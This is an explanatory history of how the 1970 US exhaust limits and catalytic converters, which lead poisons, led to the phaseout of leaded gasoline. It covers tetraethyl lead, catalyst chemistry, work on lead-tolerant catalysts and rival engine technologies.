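# How catalytic converter requirements forced the phaseout of leaded gasoline

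## Lead in gasoline and the control of car exhaust before 1975

Leaded gasoline contains a lead compound, usually tetraethyl lead (TEL), that refiners add to prevent engine knock. It went on sale in the United States in 1923 and was the standard car fuel there and in much of the world for the next half century. Its decline began with smog rules that limited other exhaust pollutants. To meet those limits, American carmakers fitted most new cars from the 1975 model year with a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe in which platinum-group metals turn harmful gases into less harmful ones. Lead disables those metals, so the new cars needed unleaded fuel, and demand for leaded gasoline fell as older cars wore out. Governments also limited lead to protect health, which contributed to the decline. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021.

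### Knock, octane and tetraethyl lead

In a gasoline engine, a piston squeezes a mixture of fuel and air into the top of a cylinder, and a spark plug lights it. A flame spreads through the mixture, and the hot gas drives the piston down. But squeezing also heats the mixture, and part of it can ignite by itself before the flame arrives. The pressure then rises too early and too abruptly, causing a metallic rattle called knock. Knock wastes power and damages the engine if it goes on long enough.

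A fuel's octane rating measures how well it resists igniting too early, which is called knocking. An engine that compresses the mixture of fuel and air more before burning it gets more work out of each gallon but is more likely to knock, so it needs fuel with a higher octane rating. According to an appeals court opinion from a lawsuit over lead, printed in the Environmental Law Reporter (1975), an engine gives its full power only if the mixture burns at the moment of greatest compression. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) notes that a car runs poorly on fuel of lower octane than its engine was designed for. Once carmakers had built engines around high-octane gasoline, refiners had to go on supplying it.

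TEL gave them a cheap way to do so. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005), a history of the additive, dates the discovery to December 9, 1921, when researchers at General Motors (GM) in Dayton, Ohio, found that 2 to 4 grams of TEL in a gallon suppressed knock. Thomas Midgley ran the laboratory and Charles Kettering headed GM's research. In the hot cylinder, TEL breaks down and releases lead and lead oxide, which capture the short-lived molecular fragments that would otherwise carry the early ignition forward. The rest of the molecule, four ethyl groups, serves only to keep the lead dissolved in the fuel. Lead left in the cylinder would soon have fouled the engine, so suppliers added chlorine and bromine compounds that turned it into volatile salts. These salts left with the exhaust and would later carry lead into the catalytic converter.

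GM's researchers knew of other antiknock additives. TEL was not technically the best of them, according to Kovarik, but a penny's worth would treat a gallon. GM could also patent its use. In 1923 Midgley calculated that leaded fuel might take 20 percent of the gasoline market and earn a profit of 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. Ethyl alcohol, already common in racing fuel, cost more for the same gain in octane.

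A refiner could also raise octane by changing the gasoline itself. Reforming and isomerization rearrange low-octane molecules into shapes that resist knock, and alkylation joins small molecules into larger, branched ones. These processes require equipment, and refiners argued in the lawsuit over lead that they would also require more crude oil. They said TEL let a refinery make several grades of gasoline with minimal processing equipment. That was a real saving, but it doesn't show that lead was indispensable. When US rules forced refiners to replace lead in the 1980s, Newell and Rogers report, isomerization supplied about 40 percent of the missing octane and additives such as methyl tertiary-butyl ether (MTBE) supplied about a third.

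Newell and Rogers also attribute the choice of lead to ignorance of its dangers, which may be true of motorists and many refiners but is hard to believe of the companies that developed TEL. Kovarik describes letters warning Midgley and Kettering from scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Harvard and Yale. The US Public Health Service also wrote to ask whether leaded gasoline might be a serious menace to public health. Midgley answered that the question had received very serious consideration, but admitted that nobody had taken any experimental data.

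The first people to die were workers who made the compound. In October 1924, men at a Standard Oil refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, became delusional and violent from lead poisoning. Five died within a week, and Kovarik gives a total of seven deaths at the plant, in addition to those at GM and DuPont sites. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the fuel. At a federal conference in May 1925, officials of the companies behind TEL argued that no substitute existed. The Surgeon General then appointed a committee, whose report appeared in the U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926). According to LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead*, a chemistry teaching text, the decision to let sales continue was based on a physical examination of service station workers in October 1925. Most of the men appeared healthy. Many had abnormal blood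 cells, but the examiners did not recognize these as a warning, and no test for lead in the blood yet existed. The committee found "no good reason" to keep the prohibition. It strongly recommended further independent study, but none followed.

Within a few years nearly all American gasoline contained lead. The share was still about 90 percent half a century later, according to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, in *Ethyl Corporation, Petitioner, v. Environmental Protection Agency, Respondent* (1976). The court also found that cars accounted for approximately 90 percent of the lead in the country's air. In November 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which President Richard Nixon had established in 1970, announced its first limits on the lead content of all grades of gasoline. Its press release said that "well over 200,000 tons a year" of lead went into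 gasoline (EPA 1973). The EPA later gave the average for 1973 as 2 to 3 grams per gallon.

### Smog and the exhaust limits of 1970

The effort to clean up car exhaust began in response to smog over Los Angeles rather than concern about lead. In the early 1950s, a California researcher traced the smog to pollutants from traffic. A typical new car of the time emitted nearly 13 grams of hydrocarbons, 3.6 grams of nitrogen oxides and 87 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, according to the EPA's *Timeline of Major Accomplishments in Transportation, Air Pollution, and Climate Change*.

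Hydrocarbons in exhaust are unburnt or partly burnt fuel. Nitrogen oxides form when the heat of combustion makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine. In sunlight, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides react to produce ozone and other irritants, the main ingredients of Los Angeles smog. Carbon monoxide, which forms when fuel burns with too little oxygen, contributes little to the haze but is poisonous. Adjusting the engine has limited benefit because reducing some pollutants can increase others. A mixture with somewhat more air burns more completely and leaves less carbon monoxide and fewer hydrocarbons, but it produces more nitrogen oxides. Extra fuel has the opposite effect.

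In the *Clean Air Amendments of 1970*, the U.S. Congress set the percentage cuts in car emissions and left the EPA to convert them into grams per mile. Section 202(b) required carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from model year 1975 cars to be at least 90 percent below what the model year 1970 standards allowed. Starting with model year 1976, nitrogen oxide emissions had to be at least 90 percent below the average the EPA measured from model year 1971 cars, because no federal nitrogen oxide standard applied to those cars.

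Nobody was then selling cars that clean, and Congress strictly limited how long manufacturers could delay. A company could ask the EPA to suspend a deadline for only one year. It had to show that effective technology was not available, and the agency had to find that the company had made every effort in good faith and that the delay was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare. Congress also had the National Academy of Sciences study whether the limits were feasible, and its findings counted in the decision. A manufacturer that sold cars without an EPA certificate of conformity risked a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per car.

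The limits also applied throughout a car's useful life, which Congress set at five years or 50,000 miles, whichever came first. Whatever equipment a manufacturer chose therefore had to keep working that long on the gasoline drivers could buy, nearly all of which contained lead.

Section 202 is a performance standard. It sets the required result and leaves the method open, so Congress did not require manufacturers to install catalytic converters. A manufacturer could redesign the engine, clean the exhaust after it left the engine, or do both. Congress also told the EPA how to proceed if someone submitted a new power source or propulsion system for certification.

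### What a converter does

A catalyst is a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction and comes out of it unchanged. In a converter, the catalyst is a thin scattering of platinum-group metals on a porous coating over a ceramic honeycomb or, in early GM models, a bed of small pellets. This structure gives the metal a large surface area for the exhaust to flow across. Pollutant molecules settle on the metal, react there and leave, freeing the site for others. The metal has to be hot, around 400 °C, so engineers place the converter close to the engine.

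The converters of the mid-1970s carried out oxidation. They finished the burning that the engine had left incomplete, with oxygen from the exhaust or from a pump that blew in extra air:

- carbon monoxide: 2CO + O₂ → 2CO₂
- a hydrocarbon such as octane: 2C₈H₁₈ + 25O₂ → 16CO₂ + 18H₂O

Nitrogen oxides must instead have their oxygen removed. Later converters, known as three-way converters, also do this, using rhodium. In one such reaction, nitric oxide loses its oxygen to carbon monoxide, forming nitrogen and carbon dioxide (2NO + 2CO → N₂ + 2CO₂). All the reactions run well together only if the engine receives almost exactly as much air as its fuel needs, which requires an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and automatic control of the air-fuel mixture. Most new American cars had such a system from 1981.

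Catalytic converters were developed before the law required them. Eugene Houdry, a French engineer who had moved to the United States, began working on car exhaust in the 1950s after reading early studies of Los Angeles smog, and he patented a converter. Warehouses used his converters on forklifts, which ran on unleaded gasoline. In ordinary cars, the lead in gasoline would coat the catalyst and stop it from working.

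### Two grounds for regulating a fuel

Congress knew of this conflict when it drafted the 1970 law, and it gave the EPA power over fuel as well as cars. Section 211(c)(1) allowed the agency to "control or prohibit" the manufacture and sale of a fuel or additive on either of two grounds. Clause (A) applied if emissions from the additive "will endanger the public health or welfare". Clause (B) applied if they would "impair to a significant degree the performance of any emission control device" that was in general use, or developed enough to come into general use within a reasonable time after the EPA regulated the fuel.

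Lead was the obvious target of both clauses. A legal commentary, the Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* (2011), recounts how Representative Staggers of West Virginia assured a colleague on the House floor that clause (A) would, for the first time, let the government order lead removed from gasoline. As for clause (B), the Senate committee wrote in its report that "catalytic mufflers may be essential" to meeting the new exhaust limits. Judge J. Skelly Wright quoted that passage when the D.C. Circuit ruled on the EPA's unleaded fuel regulations (Wright (1974), in *Amoco Oil Company et al., Petitioners, v. Environmental Protection Agency, Respondent*). So although Congress named no device in section 202, legislators had foreseen that the exhaust limits might affect leaded gasoline and had written a power to deal with that effect.

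The two clauses called for different kinds of proof. Before acting on health grounds, the EPA had to consider all the relevant medical and scientific evidence and whether other feasible means could achieve the exhaust standards. Harm to health was difficult to prove in the early 1970s. People took in lead from food and old paint as well as from the air, and once it was in the blood nobody could tell one source from another, as the D.C. Circuit later explained. The evidence that exhaust harmed children was still in dispute. Under clause (B), the agency had to weigh scientific and economic data, including a cost-benefit analysis comparing control devices that needed the fuel restriction with devices that did not, but it needed no finding about health. Engineers could settle much of that by running engines on leaded and unleaded fuel and measuring the exhaust. Under either clause, the EPA could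 prohibit an additive outright only if it also found that the replacement would not be as dangerous or worse.

Clause (B) was easier to satisfy but narrower, because it protected emission control devices, which most cars on the road did not have. The Senate committee accepted this limit. The House had voted only for a power to prohibit fuels. The Senate added the word "control" so that, according to Wright, the government could secure a supply of unleaded gasoline for new cars while leaded gasoline stayed on sale for old ones. To cut the lead in older cars' fuel, the EPA would have to rely on clause (A) and the health evidence. It used clause (B) first, in January 1973, to require many filling stations to stock an unleaded grade.

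## How lead disables a catalytic converter

The EPA's January 1973 order to stock unleaded gasoline rested on a finding that lead impairs catalytic converters. Oil companies challenged the order in court on many grounds, but Wright noted in his opinion that they conceded this point. The details of how lead impairs converters still mattered because they determined how close to lead-free the new gasoline had to be, and whether a tougher catalyst could have let drivers keep using leaded gasoline.

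### From the cylinder to the catalyst

Scavengers are the chlorine and bromine compounds that suppliers mixed into TEL so that lead would not foul the engine, chiefly ethylene dibromide and ethylene dichloride. Ryan, Terry and Leffingwell, in *Ethylene dibromide*, explain that the scavenger converts lead oxides into lead halides, which leave more easily with the exhaust. Halides are compounds of chlorine, bromine and the elements related to them. In the flame, ethylene dibromide gives off hydrogen bromide, which reacts with the oxide:

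- PbO + 2HBr → PbBr₂ + H₂O

Ethylene dichloride produces lead chloride in the same way, and the two additives together produce a mixed salt, lead chlorobromide. Some of the lead also reacts with sulfur from the gasoline to form lead sulfate.

In a car without a converter, most of the lead in the exhaust leaves through the tailpipe or settles along the way. Lead also settles inside a converter, because the large surface that catches pollutant molecules catches lead too.

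The US Bureau of Mines measured lead's effect on catalytic converters, then called catalytic mufflers, well before the exhaust limits of 1970. Hofer (1963), in *Effect Of Lead Deposits On Activity Of Automotive Exhaust Catalysts*, reported that the exhaust particles consisted mainly of lead sulfate, a related oxysulfate and lead chlorobromide, and that their deposits made the catalyst less active. Hofer passed a test gas over the catalyst and measured the temperature at which it converted half of the isopentane, a hydrocarbon found in gasoline. A more active catalyst does this at a lower temperature. After 20,000 miles of operation, the temperature required had risen from 400 °C to 500 °C.

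That result came from the outlet end of the catalyst bed, and the rest of the bed was in worse condition. A car with such a converter would release more hydrocarbons whenever its exhaust was cool, such as after a cold start or in slow traffic. Hofer concluded that 20,000 miles was near the limit for a catalyst, but seven years later Congress required emission controls to last 50,000 miles.

### Temporary inhibition by halides, lasting poisoning by lead

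Leaded gasoline exposes a converter to both lead and halides from the scavengers added with it, and either might cause the loss of activity. If the halides did the damage, switching to a different scavenger might solve the problem and let refiners keep the lead.

In *Scavenger and Lead Poisoning of Automotive Oxidation Catalysts* (1974), Barnes, Baron and Summers used engine and laboratory experiments to separate the effects of halide scavengers from those of lead. Scavengers without lead quickly reduced the catalyst's activity, but it recovered fully once the halide was gone. Because the effect varied with temperature and the amount of precious metal, they inferred that the scavenger molecules broke apart on the metal. The fragments occupied sites where pollutants would otherwise react, and left when the supply stopped. Catalysts containing palladium were affected more than platinum-only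 catalysts.

Lead poisoned the catalyst, causing a persistent loss of activity whether or not the fuel contained scavengers. The loss grew with the fuel's lead content and the catalyst's temperature. Ordinary leaded gasoline contained scavengers as well as lead, so it also inhibited the catalyst temporarily.

An engine with lead deposits could keep harming a catalyst after lead was removed from its fuel, at least while the fuel still contained halides. Barnes and colleagues took an engine that had previously run on leaded gasoline and gave it fuel containing halide scavengers but no lead. The catalyst was still poisoned because the scavengers, which were meant to carry lead out of the engine, had picked up old lead and carried it downstream.

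A new scavenger would not have helped much. Leaving scavengers out would have fouled the engine, and lead poisoned the catalyst even without them.

### Lead oxide on the metal and lead sulfate above it

Lead can disable a catalyst by attaching to the platinum, or by covering the porous coating so that exhaust cannot reach the platinum underneath. In *Lead Accumulation on Automotive Catalysts*, Hammerle and Graves (1983) found that both occur, at different temperatures. They aged catalysts with leaded fuel on an engine test bench and studied them in a laboratory reactor.

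Between 700 and 800 °C, lead disabled the catalyst mainly by occupying the active platinum sites as lead oxide, or perhaps as metallic lead. Pollutant molecules could still reach the platinum but had no free sites on which to react. Below 550 °C, lead sulfate built up into a barrier over platinum that might still be in good condition. Exhaust passes through a converter so quickly that too little gas could diffuse through this deposit to the platinum.

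Both kinds of damage could be temporarily reversed. Below 650 °C, lead oxide on the platinum turned into lead sulfate, which freed the metal. But the barrier consists of lead sulfate, and it grew if the catalyst stayed below 550 °C. Between 600 and 700 °C, the sulfate sintered, meaning its grains fused and drew together, leaving gaps that gas could pass through. Between 700 and 800 °C, the sulfate decomposed into lead oxide. This also opened the barrier, but lead oxide poisons platinum at those temperatures.

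Changing the temperature altered the lead's form and location but did not reliably remove it, and further driving on leaded fuel added more. Hammerle and Graves found that with continued exposure the catalyst failed again, through whichever mechanism dominated at its temperature.

Differences in test temperature may explain why some results seem to conflict. Barnes and colleagues found that lead did more harm to hotter catalysts. *Poisoning of platinum-rhodium automotive three-way catalysts by lead and phosphorus*, a Ford study, reported that hotter catalysts accumulated less lead and kept more of their activity. Lead forms a sulfate barrier at 500 °C but poisons the platinum at 750 °C. Well above 800 °C, lead compounds are volatile enough for much of the lead to leave with the exhaust.

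A carmaker could not simply run the converter that hot, because heat also damages catalysts. The porous coating shrinks and the fine metal particles merge, leaving less surface for the reactions. Williamson, Gandhi and colleagues (1985) found in *Durability of Automotive Catalysts for European Applications* that when they raised the maximum aging temperature from 730 to 1,000 °C, the catalyst lost about half its surface area and needed more heat before it began to convert hydrocarbons. Once hot enough, however, it converted hydrocarbons and nitric oxide better than the catalyst aged at the lower temperature, because it had retained less lead.

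### How little lead is enough

Three-way converters, the later type that also removes nitrogen oxides, were sensitive to amounts of lead that refiners would have considered a trace. In *Deactivation of Three-Way Catalysts by Fuel Contaminants* (1979), Williamson, Gandhi and colleagues aged platinum-rhodium catalysts in pulse-flame reactors, laboratory burners that simulate engine exhaust. Fuel with 1 to 6 milligrams of lead per gallon reduced the catalysts' conversion of nitric oxide, carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons.

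Ordinary American gasoline in 1973 contained 2 to 3 grams of lead per gallon, at least 300 times the highest trace level in the 1979 tests. Partial cuts would not have brought it close to that level. By March 1982, the British government had decided to reduce the limit for petrol from 0.4 to 0.15 grams per litre, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament (*HC Deb 24 March 1982 vol 20 cc365-6W*). This was a large reduction in the lead that people would breathe, but for a three-way catalyst, the new limit was still almost a hundred times the highest trace level tested in 1979.

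In the same experiments, the catalysts lost much of their activity during a period on fuel with as much lead as commercial leaded gasoline, which simulated a driver using the wrong pump. After a return to nearly lead-free fuel, the conversion of carbon monoxide recovered, but the conversion of nitric oxide and hydrocarbons, the pollutants that form smog, recovered only partly.

These findings make the legal limit for lead in unleaded gasoline look generous. The EPA had allowed up to 0.05 grams per gallon, or 50 milligrams, because some lead remained in the pipes, tanks and trucks that had carried leaded fuel for decades. Wright explained that the agency expected this limit to keep the average at or below 0.03 grams per gallon, since most deliveries would contain less than the maximum. Witnesses had testified that gasoline with a higher average poisons converters, and their testimony was supported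 by experiments and uncontradicted.

Thirty milligrams is still five times the highest trace level that Williamson and colleagues found harmful in 1979. Part of the difference arises because the witnesses in 1972 were discussing first-generation converters, whereas the later tests used three-way catalysts. The definition of poisoning also matters, because a loss of activity measured in a laboratory need not make a car fail its emission limit, especially if the manufacturer used enough precious metal to allow for some decline. Traces of lead did not prevent carmakers from selling three-way converters across the United States in the 1980s.

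How much lead a catalyst could tolerate depended on how people drove. The 1985 tests by Williamson and colleagues simulated long periods at high speed on a German autobahn, using catalysts with more precious metal than those in American cars. With 3 milligrams of lead per litre of fuel (about 11 per gallon), the catalysts kept substantial activity even after aging at 900 to 1,000 °C. Raising the lead from 3 towards 10 milligrams per litre at 1,000 °C sharply reduced performance, and within the equivalent of 6,400 km the catalyst could no longer oxidize saturated hydrocarbons properly. Fuel with 10 milligrams per litre (38 per gallon) would have counted as unleaded under the American definition.

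### Catalysts that tolerated lead

Lord Nathan told the House of Lords in 1985 that lead in petrol makes catalysts useless (Hansard, *HL Deb 22 April 1985 vol 462 cc953-75*, 1985). For some years, though, chemists in Europe worked on the assumption that lead and converters were incompatible only to a degree. European governments were tightening their exhaust limits and seemed likely to require oxidation catalysts, but around 1980 few people expected them to introduce unleaded petrol soon. A catalyst that survived on leaded petrol would therefore have had a large market.

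Even conventional catalyst materials differed considerably in how well they tolerated lead. White and Zakrajsek (1981), in *Implications of Precious Metal Catalysts with Leaded Fuels*, tested a range of catalysts on fuel with 0.4 grams of lead per litre and found that platinum alone did better than platinum with palladium. Catalysts also kept far more of their performance under varying running conditions than under constant ones. White and Zakrajsek suggested that hydrogen chloride and hydrogen bromide from the scavengers might remove lead from the catalyst, as they do from the cylinder, if the temperature moved above and below 550 °C in the right balance. If so, the scavengers both inhibited the catalyst and helped to clean it. Ordinary driving varies the temperature, but manufacturers could not rely on every owner to vary it in the right proportion.

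Johnson Matthey, a British company that supplied converters to the car industry, made the most progress toward a lead-tolerant system. In 1981 it reported that its first had lasted 50,000 km on the road with leaded fuel. That figure, the company's own, was considerably higher than the 32,000 km (20,000 miles) that Hofer had thought near the limit, but well short of the 80,000 km (50,000 miles) required in the United States.

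Harrison, Taylor and colleagues (1983), in *Lead Species in Vehicle Exhaust*, built a thermodynamic model to work out which lead compounds a catalyst would encounter. The model calculated which compounds would be gases and which would settle out as solids at a given temperature and oxygen content. They compared the results with engine tests. A designer could then try to keep the converter in conditions where less lead would attack it.

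Chemists also altered the catalyst itself. In *Process for making a lead-tolerant catalyst system for purifying exhaust*, a patent granted to Johnson Matthey in 1985, Harrison and Diwell started with a metal honeycomb coated with ceria, an oxide of cerium, and alumina, the porous material that holds the platinum. They soaked it in a barium solution and fired it at 550 °C, then added the platinum and fired it again. For comparison, they made a second catalyst from the same ingredients but added the barium and platinum together, without the intermediate firing.

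Both catalysts were exposed for 32 hours to exhaust from a burner running on leaded petrol, with a reported lead level of 0.4 grams per litre. The table gives the percentage of each hydrocarbon that the catalysts burned in exhaust heated to 600 °C.

| Hydrocarbon | Separate firing, fresh | Separate firing, after 32 hours | Comparison, fresh | Comparison, after 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methane | 99.4 | 44.2 | 97.0 | 25.9 |
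| Ethane | 100 | 67.8 | 100 | 48.6 |
| Propane | 100 | 74.8 | 100 | 57.5 |

The extra firing helped. After 32 hours, the improved catalyst let through about a quarter of the propane, while the comparison catalyst let through more than two fifths. But the improved catalyst had let through none when fresh. If the burner aged a catalyst at about the same rate as an engine, 32 hours would equal only 1,600 km of driving at an average of 50 km an hour.

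Carbon monoxide was much less of a problem than propane. The improved catalyst converted half the carbon monoxide at 185 °C when fresh and at 216 °C after the test, well below the temperature of hot exhaust. The temperature needed to convert half the propane rose from 294 to 517 °C. The 1979 tests on three-way catalysts had shown a similar difference between carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. A lead-tolerant catalyst might therefore have worked quite well under a rule aimed mainly at carbon monoxide.

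The figures do not show how much better the new catalyst was than one in ordinary use, because the comparison catalyst also contained barium and ceria, which Harrison and Diwell thought improved lead tolerance. They also did not test the removal of nitrogen oxides. They acknowledged that platinum-metal catalysts had not been used commercially with leaded petrol, and that earlier attempts to protect them with barium had not improved them enough. The application dates from June 1983, two years after the company announced its 50,000 km result.

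Other inventors tried other materials. The British patent document *Exhaust gas purification catalyst* describes a catalyst with the precious metal on particles of ceria, a combination said to repel lead compounds. The American patent *Lead-Tolerant Catalyst System for Treating Exhaust Gas Containing Lead Compounds* proposes a protective layer of zirconia over the metal.

### Why they did not save leaded fuel

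A lead-tolerant catalyst could at best remove the engineering objection to leaded petrol, but would not remove the lead. Lead is an element, so no catalyst can turn it into something harmless, and a catalyst that keeps lead off its surface lets it out through the tailpipe. In 1981 a member of the British Parliament asked whether the government would encourage such catalysts to reduce lead pollution. David Howell, the Transport Secretary, replied that they "would have no effect on lead emissions" (Hansard, *HC Deb 01 December 1981 vol 14 cc99-100W*, 1981). He expected the limit on lead in petrol due at the end of 1985 to cut lead emissions by more than 60 percent.

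Health concerns soon also undermined the commercial case. In April 1983 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which advised the British government, recommended that new cars be required to run on lead-free petrol by 1990. The government accepted this and pressed for action in the European Community. In March 1985 the Community's ministers adopted Directive 85/210/EEC. According to IEEP (2022), a European environmental policy institute, the directive required member states to make unleaded petrol available and to promote its widest possible use.

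The exhaust limits then under discussion required more than lead-tolerant catalysts had achieved. West Germany wanted limits that only three-way converters could meet, and traces of lead damaged these converters most easily. Britain preferred lean-burn engines, which use enough extra air to cool the flame and so form less nitrogen oxide. These engines were cheaper, but Lord Nathan explained in the Hansard debate that they needed an oxidation catalyst because they emitted unburnt hydrocarbons. He therefore called lead-free petrol an "essential prerequisite" for either approach.

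The evidence supports him on three-way converters, but he overstated the case on lean-burn engines, which could use the type of oxidation catalyst that Johnson Matthey had been trying to adapt to leaded petrol. After exposure to lead, however, the company's patented catalyst handled hydrocarbons worse than other pollutants. Once every member state had to provide unleaded petrol by 1989, carmakers had little reason to accept a catalyst that lost a quarter of its propane conversion in 32 hours when a conventional one would last for years on the new fuel. By 1985 Johnson Matthey was preparing to supply Europe with three-way catalysts and, for lean-burn engines, oxidation catalysts of platinum and palladium, the combination that had done worse than pure platinum on leaded fuel.

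## Why carmakers chose the converter and the EPA ordered unleaded fuel

The 1970 law limited exhaust emissions but did not require carmakers to use catalytic converters, which needed gasoline almost free of lead. Nearly all the gasoline on sale contained lead. The limits led to the sale of unleaded fuel because most American carmakers chose converters over devices that could run on leaded fuel, and the EPA ordered filling stations to sell the fuel that converters needed.

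### General Motors calls for unleaded gasoline

In January 1970, almost a year before the exhaust limits became law, GM's president, Edward Cole, announced that the company could make all its engines run on unleaded gasoline from the 1971 model year by lowering their compression ratios. The engines could then use lower-octane gasoline, which is easier to make without lead. According to Ate Up With Motor's *Getting the Lead Out*, a history of leaded gasoline and the Chevrolet Camaro, the announcement startled many in the car industry, although GM had sold its share of the Ethyl Corporation, which marketed TEL, in 1962. Around the same time, Ford's chairman, Henry Ford II, wrote to 19 oil companies asking them to offer lead-free fuel.

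The oil industry had some warning. In 1969 Robert Finch, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, proposed that the major companies begin phasing out leaded gasoline in mid-1971. In May 1969 the industry's trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, heard a paper on future low-emission engines and their fuels. The paper included GM's data on how TEL affected emissions and engine performance, according to a letter from General Motors (1970) to the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

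GM kept its promise but gave up some performance. The compression ratio of one high-performance Chevrolet engine fell from 11.0 to 9.0. Chevrolet put the loss at about 15 horsepower, but *Car and Driver* estimated more than 40. Wagner (1971) reported in *Motor Gasoline and Automotive Air Pollution* that Ford and GM were designing all or nearly all their new models for unleaded gasoline with a Research octane number of 91, or about 87 on a modern American pump.

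Some refiners responded with new fuels. *1971 Cars and the "New" Gasolines* (1971) covers 146 regular gasolines bought at service stations around the country, including unleaded and low-lead ones. But the 1971 cars could run on unleaded gasoline without needing it, and leaded fuel did no damage that an owner would notice. GM and Ford planned to deliver new cars with leaded gasoline in the tank and advise buyers to switch afterwards, according to *Cleaner Air Unleaded petrol in America*, an October 1970 New Zealand newspaper report in Papers Past.

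A White House official quoted in the report doubted that drivers would take this advice, because "it's just cheaper to pollute than not to". The Nixon administration wanted a tax that would add about 2.3 cents to the price of a gallon of leaded gasoline, but Congress never passed it. The tax would have immediately discouraged the use of leaded fuel in every car that could do without it, whether or not the car had a converter. Without the tax, widespread use of unleaded gasoline depended on the arrival of cars that required it.

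### Cole's letter to the senators

GM supported unleaded gasoline but not the exhaust limits. On September 17, 1970, Cole wrote to Edmund Muskie of Maine, who was steering the clean air bill through the Senate, and sent copies to other senators. The whole letter appears in the Congressional Record's *National Air Quality Standards Act of 1970* (1970) because Senator Robert Griffin believed Muskie had quoted a paragraph from it out of context.

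Cole told Muskie that meeting the limits in 1975 "simply is not technologically possible". The bill called for a 90 percent cut from 1970 emissions levels, which were already well below those of uncontrolled cars. Cole calculated that hydrocarbons would have to fall 98 percent and carbon monoxide 97.5 percent from the levels of 1960 cars. GM expected to meet the federal government's own proposal for 1975, which would have cut hydrocarbons by 95 percent and carbon monoxide by 86 percent from the same levels. The Senate bill allowed less than half the hydrocarbons and less than a fifth of the carbon monoxide allowed under that proposal.

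Some of GM's experimental cars already had very low emissions, but Cole said that building a laboratory car was different from building millions of production cars that had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles. He compared the task to mass-producing moon rockets. He asked Congress to let the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare decide what limits public health required and whether the technology to meet them existed. Congress kept the 90 percent cut and the 1975 date, and allowed only the one-year suspension.

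In the letter's only sentence about fuel, Cole wrote that GM's ability to reduce particulates, the solid particles in exhaust, "would depend absolutely on the availability of unleaded fuel". Many of those particles were lead compounds, so removing lead from gasoline would have reduced them even in a car without a converter. Cole did not mention catalysts. The final law set percentage cuts for hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides but none for particulates, so it dropped the requirement that Cole had said depended on unleaded fuel.

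By October, according to the report in Papers Past, the carmakers had broadened their case and were saying that they could not meet the 1975 standards at all if leaded gasoline stayed in use. That was true of cars with converters, but much less clearly true of cars using the alternatives to converters.

### Rivals that could run on leaded fuel

*Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson, 2016) describes the 1970 law as technology-forcing because no equipment then in use could meet its limits. The main alternatives to the converter were the thermal reactor and Honda's CVCC engine. Lead additive makers also promoted lead traps, which could have removed much of the lead from exhaust but not the pollutants Congress had limited.

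A thermal reactor is an enlarged, insulated exhaust manifold, the set of passages that collects gas from the cylinders. It keeps the gas hot long enough to burn carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons without a catalyst. In the "rich" version, the engine receives extra fuel, which reduces the formation of nitrogen oxides and leaves enough unburnt fuel in the exhaust to keep the reactor hot. A talk printed in *Is it a kandy kolored streamline baby* (The Harvard Crimson, April 1970) described cars already running with rich reactors. They controlled all the main pollutants but used about 25 percent more fuel than ordinary cars, or another 200 gallons a year for a driver who would otherwise have bought 800.

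A thermal reactor could run on leaded gasoline because it had no catalyst for lead to poison. Lead could still harm it, and the speaker reported that lead had caused problems in every system on display. The extra fuel the reactor used was probably the greater obstacle. Mazda sold rotary-engine cars with thermal reactors in the United States, and their fuel consumption became a serious handicap after the oil embargo of October 1973.

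DuPont and Ethyl made TEL, so they had an obvious interest in equipment that would let drivers keep using it. A lead trap was a chamber in the exhaust system where lead particles could clump together and settle before they reached the air. It addressed the health objection to lead but did nothing about carbon monoxide or nitrogen oxides, so meeting the smog limits required another device, such as a thermal reactor.

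A carmaker might have put a lead trap ahead of the converter to protect the catalyst, but the trap would have had to catch nearly all the lead. If a car burned gasoline with 2 grams of lead per gallon and the trap caught 90 percent of it, 0.2 grams per gallon would still have reached the converter. The EPA was trying to keep the average in converter cars' fuel at or below 0.03 grams per gallon. To match that, the trap would have had to catch 98.5 percent of the lead for 50,000 miles.

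Honda's CVCC (compound vortex controlled combustion) engine was the converter's most serious rival. Each cylinder has a small extra chamber next to the spark plug, where a fuel-rich mixture lights easily. The flame then spreads into the main chamber and burns a mixture too lean for a spark to light reliably. The excess air there leaves little carbon monoxide, the mixture burns cool enough to limit nitrogen oxides, and the exhaust stays hot long enough to burn most of the remaining hydrocarbons.

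The EPA tested Honda's CVCC engine in December 1972 and found that it met the original 1975 limits. The engine could use leaded or unleaded gasoline. Honda sold a CVCC version of its small Civic without a converter in the United States from the 1975 model year. Honda also modified a Chevrolet V8 to work the same way, which weakened the objection that the method suited only small engines.

These results showed that cars could meet the 1975 limits without unleaded fuel, but American carmakers could not easily switch to the CVCC engine. It needs a different cylinder head and carburetor, so they would have had to retool production of many engine types within two or three years. The engine also emitted considerably more nitrogen oxides than the law would allow from 1976, so a manufacturer that rebuilt its engine lines around it might soon have needed a catalyst anyway.

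### The case for converters in Detroit

Carmakers could add a converter to the exhaust pipe of an engine they were already building. In the early 1970s, they had reduced pollutants by changing the fuel mixture and spark timing in ways that wasted fuel and made cars run badly. With a converter to clean the exhaust, engineers no longer had to adjust the engine mainly for low emissions and could tune it closer to its best setting. Cole gave this reason to a Senate subcommittee on May 30, 1973. He testified that converters gave GM more certainty of meeting the standards, with no loss of fuel economy in the limited tests so far and perhaps a gain.

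GM had also spent heavily on the technology and had 5,000 staff working on converters, according to Distillations' *Clean Machine* (2015). The EPA had no rule that named the device, so in a November 1973 press release it expected converters only on "many new cars". *Clean Machine* makes the common mistake of saying that the agency mandated them on all cars from model year 1975.

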